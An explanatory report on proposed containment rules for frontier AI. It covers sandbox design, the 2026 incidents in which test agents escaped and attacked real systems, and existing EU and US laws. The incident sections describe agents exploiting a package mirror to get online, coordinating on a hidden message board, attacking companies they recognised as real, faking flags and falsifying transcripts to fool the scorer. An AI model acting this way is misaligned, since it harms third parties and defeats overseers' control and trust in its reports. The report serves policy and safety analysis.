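# Proposed containment rules for advanced AI systems

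## What is AI containment, and what would a rule about it say?

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or change, whatever the system tries to do. It includes technical measures, such as running a model's code on a computer without an internet connection, and organisational ones, such as deciding who may connect that computer to the internet and who monitors its logs. Containment differs from alignment, which is the attempt to train a model not to try to do harm, and it has to work even if that training fails.

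A containment rule would make this practice mandatory for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (laws usually identify them by computing power, cost or revenue). It would apply mainly to internal use, which means running a model inside the company that built it, including in tests, before or without public release. Tests matter because evaluators often switch off a model's other safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous requests, but the company explains in its August 2026 technical report that it measures how well a model can attack computers without those filters in place. Safety then depends mostly on the test environment keeping the model inside. In July 2026 that failed, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This escape and others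 made containment a political issue.

### How a sandbox works

The basic tool is the sandbox. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *Sandbox* as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from every resource it isn't authorised to use. AI developers use sandboxes for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or opening web pages. The sandbox confines the model's actions, but the model itself usually runs elsewhere. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the controlling software stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests.

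Suppose a tester asks an agent to write a program that turns weather records into charts. The agent's commands usually run in a container. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, decides which program may use which file, memory or network connection. A container gives the agent's code a private view of these resources but runs it on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on agent sandboxes, points out that a single kernel flaw therefore exposes every container there. A virtual machine isolates the code better. Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that many cloud providers run strangers' code in slimmed-down virtual machines. Much of the software for AI agents still relies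 on ordinary containers, which are faster and work with existing tools.

Hardware can isolate an AI system further. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor, the program that approves requests and writes the log, in another. The processor isolates the two from each other and from the host's operating system. Unless the chip or its firmware has a flaw, an agent that takes over its whole virtual machine still cannot rewrite the policy or the log. Their prototype lost 51 to 70 per cent of its data throughput on network-style connections, though they expect little effect on typical agent tasks. The extreme case is the air gap, where the system has no network connection to the outside world.

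All this protects the machine that runs the agent's code, but it does little for anyone else. An agent in a perfect virtual machine can still attack strangers if it has an open internet connection. Prasakis therefore distinguishes the boundary with the host from the boundary with outside networks, which needs its own controls. A common one is an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the sandbox may contact. Anthropic enforces an allowlist for its coding agent, Claude Code, through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays all internet traffic. The proxy checks where the traffic is going but does not otherwise inspect its contents, as Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation.

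Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, need separate treatment because an agent with a valid key can get access without breaking any security. In the *Tracekit Box* design, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and a proxy outside it swaps in the real key when a request goes to an approved address. The remaining layer, monitoring, includes logs, alarms and tripwires (automatic checks that stop the system when they detect forbidden activity).

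These layers work only if every route out passes through one of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives two examples of routes that bypass them: a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox and a channel that nobody filters. Barriers can also fail because of zero-days or misconfigurations. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about when someone first exploits it. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that leaves open a connection or privilege the operators believed closed, such as one that lets a container write to the host's files. The main reason for having several layers is that operators cannot patch a zero-day in advance, whereas better management can remove misconfigurations.

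### Why designers leave a path open

The weather program now needs a charting library. Programmers usually download such libraries from public registries as packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that may require other packages. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the installation fails and testers learn little about the agent's ability. Testers can load packages beforehand, but AISI observes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task.

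Commercial products compromise between containment and internet access. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud, it goes online during setup to install what the user has specified, then works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This suits tasks whose needs are clear at the start. For other tasks, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made allowlist called "Common dependencies". GitHub turns on a similar list by default for its own agent, but warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

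For its research, OpenAI used a product called Artifactory as an internal mirror, a server that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on, so that the sandboxes never contact the public registries directly. OpenAI gives two sensible reasons for this, less direct contact with the outside and more reliable operation. The mirror is an example of a permitted path, a connection out of the sandbox that its designers allow. But the agent must be able to reach the mirror, and the mirror must be able to reach the internet, so anyone who can make the mirror send a request of their choosing has indirect internet access. OpenAI's agents got out in 2026 by exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities in Artifactory.

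Closing the path removes part of the test, but keeping it open makes the mirror part of the sandbox's boundary, so the designer has to secure it as carefully as the rest.

### From thought experiment to working agents

Researchers debated how to confine AI long before any system was capable enough to need it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes early doubts that it could be done. The writer Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a human guard into releasing it, suggested that the guard was the weak spot. Most of the technical proposals assumed an AI far more intelligent than people and therefore relied on drastic measures, such as letting it answer only a few yes-or-no questions.

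Babcock and his co-authors wanted containment measures that working engineers would use. They sorted measures into three levels by how much they burden developers. Light containment is inexpensive and convenient, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and ordinary sandboxing software. Medium containment slows the work somewhat, for example through specialised hardware or additional live supervision. Heavy containment should withstand any attack that seems theoretically possible, but would severely reduce usefulness. They predicted that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. That prediction also supports a rule that binds all competitors, although they did not draw this conclusion.

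By that classification, most of the measures described above are light, and *Airlock* is perhaps medium. The 2017 guidelines gave little reason to trust any single measure, because critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product the three researchers examined. They therefore recommended layering dissimilar mechanisms, so that no single bug would compromise the whole system, and adding tripwires and publishing the container's source code. They regarded containment as a temporary safety measure that makes it possible to test and correct a system until other safety properties can replace it.

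Early writers on containment had in mind a laboratory with a dangerous machine and a few carefully screened staff. Companies now run language-model agents in great numbers, and these agents can execute code from the start. An ordinary intruder must first get into a computer, but Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that an agent's operator has already given it that access by design, so it only has to escape. In an early case they cite, from a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured control interface for containers and used it to read protected files.

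### Terms that a rule has to keep apart

Three confusions recur in discussions of containment, and each could send a rule to the wrong target.

The word "sandbox" also has a legal meaning. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme for testing new products under an authority's supervision. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a company in such a scheme is exempt from administrative fines if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but remains liable for damage to third parties. In May 2026, when only one of the 27 member states had a working scheme, EU legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline for setting up these schemes to August 2027. A regulatory sandbox need not restrict what a program can reach, so a company could take part in one without using a technical sandbox. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and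 Murillo (2026) describe the boundary of a regulatory sandbox as procedural and legal, and its output as approvals, plans and reports, which cannot by themselves validate a system technically.

Containment limits what a running model's actions can affect outside the environment it runs in, while weight security protects the numbers the model acquired in training, mostly from thieves, spies and disloyal staff. Anyone who copies these weights has the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists more isolated sandboxes and tighter control of access to weights as separate measures. The two problems overlap when an escaped agent reaches the storage that holds its own weights. But a rule requiring one kind of protection would not ensure the other, since a company could secure its weights perfectly and still let the model run commands on an open network.

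The third confusion is between closed-source components and closed-weight models. A closed-source component is software whose source code outsiders may not inspect, and in a containment rule the term refers to parts of the sandbox. A closed-weight model is an AI model whose developer does not publish its weights. A sandbox can be closed-source whether or not the model inside it is closed-weight. For example, a laboratory could test an open-weight model inside Docker Sandboxes, which Prasakis classes as not open-source, or a closed-weight model with AISI's open-source toolkit. The argument for an open-source sandbox is that outsiders can look for faults in it, and a ban on closed-source components would not require anyone to publish a model.

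### Four kinds of rule

A legislator can regulate how the barrier is built, how well it withstands attack, how the developer reasons about it, or what happens after it fails. The clauses below are illustrations and are not taken from any bill or statute.

| Kind of rule | Specimen clause (illustration) | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | "A frontier developer shall test offensive cyber capabilities only on computers with no connection to the internet, whether direct or through another service." | Network layout and settings |
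| Test rule | "A frontier developer shall not begin such tests until an independent red team has tried for thirty days to break out of the sandbox and has failed." | The red team's access, methods and findings |
| Process rule | "A frontier developer shall keep a current safety case for every sandbox in which it runs a frontier model, and shall produce it on request." | The written argument and its evidence |
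| Reporting rule | "A frontier developer shall notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering that an AI system has acted outside its sandbox." | Logs, and the time of the notice |

Design rules are the easiest to check, but what they achieve depends on small differences in wording. OpenAI says that the workloads involved in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access, so a clause that forbade only direct connections would have allowed them. Adding the words "or through another service" closes that gap, but it also bans the package mirror that the weather program depends on. Babcock and colleagues point out that even a complete air gap does not stop an AI from tampering with the test, the monitoring or the hardware it runs on.

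A test rule lets the developer choose the containment technology but requires a test of whether it works. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its faults. A breakout test is a red team's supervised attempt, by people or AI models, to get out of a sandbox. The rule's drafter has to define what counts as getting out. In the benchmark of Marchand and colleagues, an agent succeeds if it reads a particular file on the machine that hosts its container. That machine is itself a virtual machine, so a successful agent is still confined. The benchmark doesn't cover attacks on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, so a regulator couldn't use a pass as evidence that the virtual machine would contain the agent.

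Process rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They adapt most easily to new technology because the developer explains its own design. They also depend heavily on the reviewer's expertise, since a regulator without engineers can check little more than whether the document exists. Singh and colleagues would treat a safety claim as only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs, so a reviewer could start by examining that evidence.

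A reporting rule helps by warning the victims and other developers who use the same software. It doesn't prevent the first escape, and no warning can go out until the developer notices it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026, but the company didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, so the 72-hour period in the specimen clause would have started eleven days late. Reporting rules are much more useful when developers also have a duty to monitor.

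### From pledge to statute

Each of these rules can be more or less binding. A company pledge is at the weak end because the company writes the terms and can change them. OpenAI's August 2026 plan, for example, includes a design commitment to run high-risk code only in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also includes a testing commitment to have its own models regularly attack its research systems, and an internal alarm target of 30 minutes.

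A technical standard sets out how to build or test something and comes from a recognised body outside the company. Developers may choose whether to follow it, but it gives customers, insurers and courts a common basis for judging their work. A procurement condition adds a financial incentive, because the buyer, often a government, purchases only from developers that meet the requirement. It can be introduced quickly, often without new legislation, but it affects only developers that want the contract. A statute with penalties covers every developer within its scope, including unwilling ones, and can give an authority the power to inspect, fine or halt a test.

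These instruments often work together. A statute can state a duty in one sentence and refer to a standard for the technical detail, so the legislature does not have to name products whose flaws may surface within two years. How binding an instrument is also affects which kind of rule is prudent. Engineers can correct a mistaken design rule in a company pledge within a week, but the same mistake in a statute binds every developer until the legislature amends it.

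## What happened when AI models left their test environments in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's agents got out by breaking through a barrier, Anthropic's used a connection that the testers believed was closed, and AISI's had internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed.

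### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a secret string called a flag. As in its other tests of this kind, OpenAI switched off its classifiers, which filter dangerous requests. It also left out the system prompts that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. One of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

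Containment failed at Artifactory, the package mirror, after two months of signs of trouble. On 8 May an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried and failed to get online through Artifactory. Within days agents were leaving notes for one another on the service, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through a request-forgery flaw, which let them make the server contact other addresses on their behalf. An internal team observed some of this at about the same time. In late June agents exploited an access-control flaw and gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

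On 4 July the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. Engineers then found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service, revoked a password that many sandboxes had shared, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Minutes after midnight UTC, agents were online again through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how much the agents were communicating, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

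METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the following days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an improvised message board inside Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

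On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers by exploiting code-injection flaws in the system that processes uploaded datasets. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that one system manages. They also used a customer's program at the cloud company Modal as their base of operations and stored material in a user account at a firm that OpenAI does not name.

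The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. They also changed a private code repository, but none of the changes went into use. Customers lost less than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to its summary of the timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

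Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model behind it. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines.

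OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents had again gained administrator access in a break-in separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating that break-in, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Identifying the source of the attack had taken nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

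Accounts differ on why the agents did this. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. It reports that within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce valid flags without solving the tasks, but assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI never had such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

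METR's evidence on motive is better than Hugging Face's, which consisted mostly of recorded actions, but it still has limits. METR's staff spent six days on the premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under review, which excluded the events of May. It could also redact non-public material, although METR says no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions.

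The benchmark contributed to the escape. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal runs, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing time to reason than its products allow, and agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked.

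### Anthropic's search of old test runs

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have obtained internet access. The reviewers found three incidents across six runs, all in environments from Irregular, a firm that builds cyber tests for AI developers and helps to run them. In these capture-the-flag contests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

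The three incidents went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised the company as real in all four, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems.
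- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application through well-known types of weakness. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

None of these attacks needed a new vulnerability. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in one of the same partner's environments. Anthropic says it had delegated its first search to AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no further case of similar or greater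 severity emerged. The total is therefore four incidents in seven runs.

Seven runs is a tiny share of what Anthropic searched, but most of the transcripts didn't come from hacking exercises with an open connection, so the share is a poor measure of what a model does once it is online. The January case is more useful as evidence about detection, because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Irregular's work may also have caused trouble for another developer. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, that OpenAI has said other incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

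### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI's case began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* describes deliberately permissive test conditions, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

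AISI's summary attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, as reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The summary mentions one challenge and AISI's technical paper mentions two, but both give the same number of runs. The paper, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

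### Three causes and what could have stopped them

| Cause | Case | Harm outside the test | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in a barrier component | OpenAI's agents, 8–13 July 2026 | Stolen credentials, code and data at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Misconfiguration | Four incidents in seven runs of Claude models, the earliest in January 2026 | Break-ins at several organisations, with stolen credentials and data | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
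| Internet access deliberately allowed | AISI's agents, 25–28 July 2026 | None known | AISI |

Protection against an unknown flaw has to come from fewer permitted paths, a second barrier, or people who watch the test and are ready to stop it. Part of OpenAI's layered protection worked on 9 July, when network controls blocked a direct attempt to go online by an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then went through Artifactory, the package service. A ban on indirect connections, or a breakout test that included the package service, would have been relevant here.

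The unknown flaw was involved only in the last step. By 6 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and a day later it restarted the tests with a repaired version of the same setup. When agents broke into OpenAI's own network on 19 July, the weaknesses they used included a Linux flaw that was already public. Better management could have dealt with much of this without anyone having to find a zero-day first.

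Misconfiguration should be the easiest of the three to prevent. Before a test, someone can try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox and call off the test if the page loads. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths among the steps that could have prevented its incidents. Deciding who is responsible for this check is harder. Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic supplied the instructions, and neither knew that the two contradicted each other. A containment duty that covered only a developer's own computers would have missed all four incidents.

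In AISI's case no barrier failed, so a breakout test would have found nothing. An allowlist would have helped, as would monitoring that detected the first unsanctioned action instead of detecting the transfers up to three days later. AISI is also a government body, so a rule addressed to frontier developers wouldn't apply to it. OpenAI had a similar episode on 26 May, when agents in a training run with permitted, filtered web access used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

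### Dangerous models or poor engineering?

Many security specialists see the incidents mostly as a failure to follow basic security practices. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for people who defend networks, repeats the profession's long-standing advice to isolate whatever executes code and to keep credentials few and short-lived. It treats the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. Hugging Face's engineers take a similar view. In a passage from their timeline that Willison quotes, they write that machine speed makes "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because an attacker can try more routes and replace a failed one faster.

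In a sense, the test conditions also encouraged this behaviour, because every one of these models had instructions to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later ran its models through ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its earlier level. However, OpenAI was testing its own products and had an interest in a favourable result.

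The case that the models themselves were dangerous starts with METR's finding that agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning recognised it as out of scope. Many also researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own work to deceive the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Poor network design doesn't explain this behaviour. OpenAI traced part of it to training, which had rewarded models for solutions that involved probing their surroundings. Such probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

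Anthropic changed its mind about whether its incidents were failures of alignment, and its reasons are the best evidence available on the question. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure, because Claude had been told it was offline and its written reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation. By September the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. Researchers had edited the evidence in the original transcript to make the environment look more real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points in that transcript. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes two faults, which are recklessness and biased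 reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

The same method weakened a hopeful finding from July. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic also tested other models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

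AISI's results are consistent with these experiments. Every model ran in the same environment, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. If each model had a similar number of runs, the choice of model matters a great deal and the open connection only partly explains the actions. METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, though that figure also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions without leaving a sandbox.

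The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes both that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that Claude should behave properly when isolation fails. The first point matters more for a containment rule, because containment has to work whatever the model tries to do. But OpenAI's case shows why the second also matters. Closing the connection would have stopped the Claude models, which used the open path they had been given. OpenAI's agents had no such path and kept finding new flaws until they had one, so whether a sandbox is built well enough depends on which model is inside it.

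## What do laws already in force require?

In December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were the two binding laws in force that dealt specifically with the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relied on an executive order that offers developers a voluntary review.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess what dangerous things a model can do, and reduce the resulting risks. In the US, state bills that mirrored industry practice passed, while more demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed in 2024. The laws that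 passed therefore largely require what big developers were already doing before the escapes of 2026.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

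Article 55 requires a company to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing (trying to provoke harmful behaviour). The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The testing duty makes containment more important because it obliges developers to run the kind of test from which agents escaped in 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Act requires such tests. The code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply, calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one pushed to show everything it can do. For hacking tests, that usually means switching off the safeguards. Article 55 has no rule about where such a test may run.

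The cybersecurity duty comes closer, but it mostly covers the security of model weights. The code's safety and security chapter, which OpenAI has signed, lists sandboxes such as virtual machines among its protections against insiders, including models that try to copy out their own weights. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. The entry also doesn't specify how strong the sandbox must be, who should test it or which connections it may have. OpenAI's agents were already running inside virtual machines in July, and they got out through the package service.

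Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that stay inside the company that develops them. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so read literally it does not cover a research model that nobody outside the company can use. Some legal scholars argue that a model intended for the market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. Their argument hardly applies to a model like the one that did most of the damage in July, which OpenAI says it did not intend to release.

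### California: SB 53 and the auditing laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

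The law expressly covers internal use. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework or the assessment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

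Developers have a separate duty to publish a transparency report, but only when they make a model available to others. They do not need to publish one for a model they keep in-house or share only with an outside evaluator.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework or face a penalty. The law does not mention sandboxes or test environments, but it could make a containment promise in that framework enforceable. For instance, if OpenAI wrote its August pledge of two layers of network isolation into its framework, the Attorney General could sue over a breach. The company could still rewrite the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

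The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can incur it. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. Several choices that determine how well this works were still undecided in November 2026, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

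Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026 that are meant to help with the checking. SB 813 directs the state to qualify and designate "independent verification organizations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, so neither law was likely to be in force in December.

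Both laws concern the people who assess AI systems. Under SB 53, developers can choose whether to hire them. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to that bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The new organisations will assess whether models and systems comply with state law, but state law currently has no requirements for how a test environment is built.

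### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as one regulatory template. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of a reportable incident and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. The New York and Illinois statutes cover internal use in the same way as California's, and none of the three mentions sandboxes.

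Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. An amending act then brought it closer to California's SB 53 and delayed its start to 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly firmer than SB 53 because a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

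New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including information after an incident, so it could require a fuller account of an escape without new legislation. But its general power is to implement the Act, which doesn't mention network isolation, so a rule on that subject would be hard to justify.

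Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028.

From then on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Like other violations, skipping the audit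 carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

This audit is the strongest outside check in any of the state laws, but it covers the developer's compliance with the framework and transparency rules. An auditor could report that a company had skipped an annual breakout test promised in its framework, but would have very little to measure if the framework promised only "appropriate isolation". The Act doesn't require auditors to attack a sandbox themselves.

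### The federal executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The agencies had until 1 August to set this up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

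A developer can ask for a model to be classified while it is still under development, but the access period depends on a planned release, so a model meant only for internal research would never have one. The order calls for confidentiality and cybersecurity protections when the government gets access to a model, but it has no requirements for the developer's own test environment.

A developer also cannot breach the order by declining to take part, because the review is voluntary and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or approval. *Thinking Outside the Box*, a newsletter article from AI Central, observes that a developer could cross the threshold without knowing where it was, because the criteria are secret. The government has stronger powers under other laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models,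 which affected who could use the models but did not change the conditions of internal testing.

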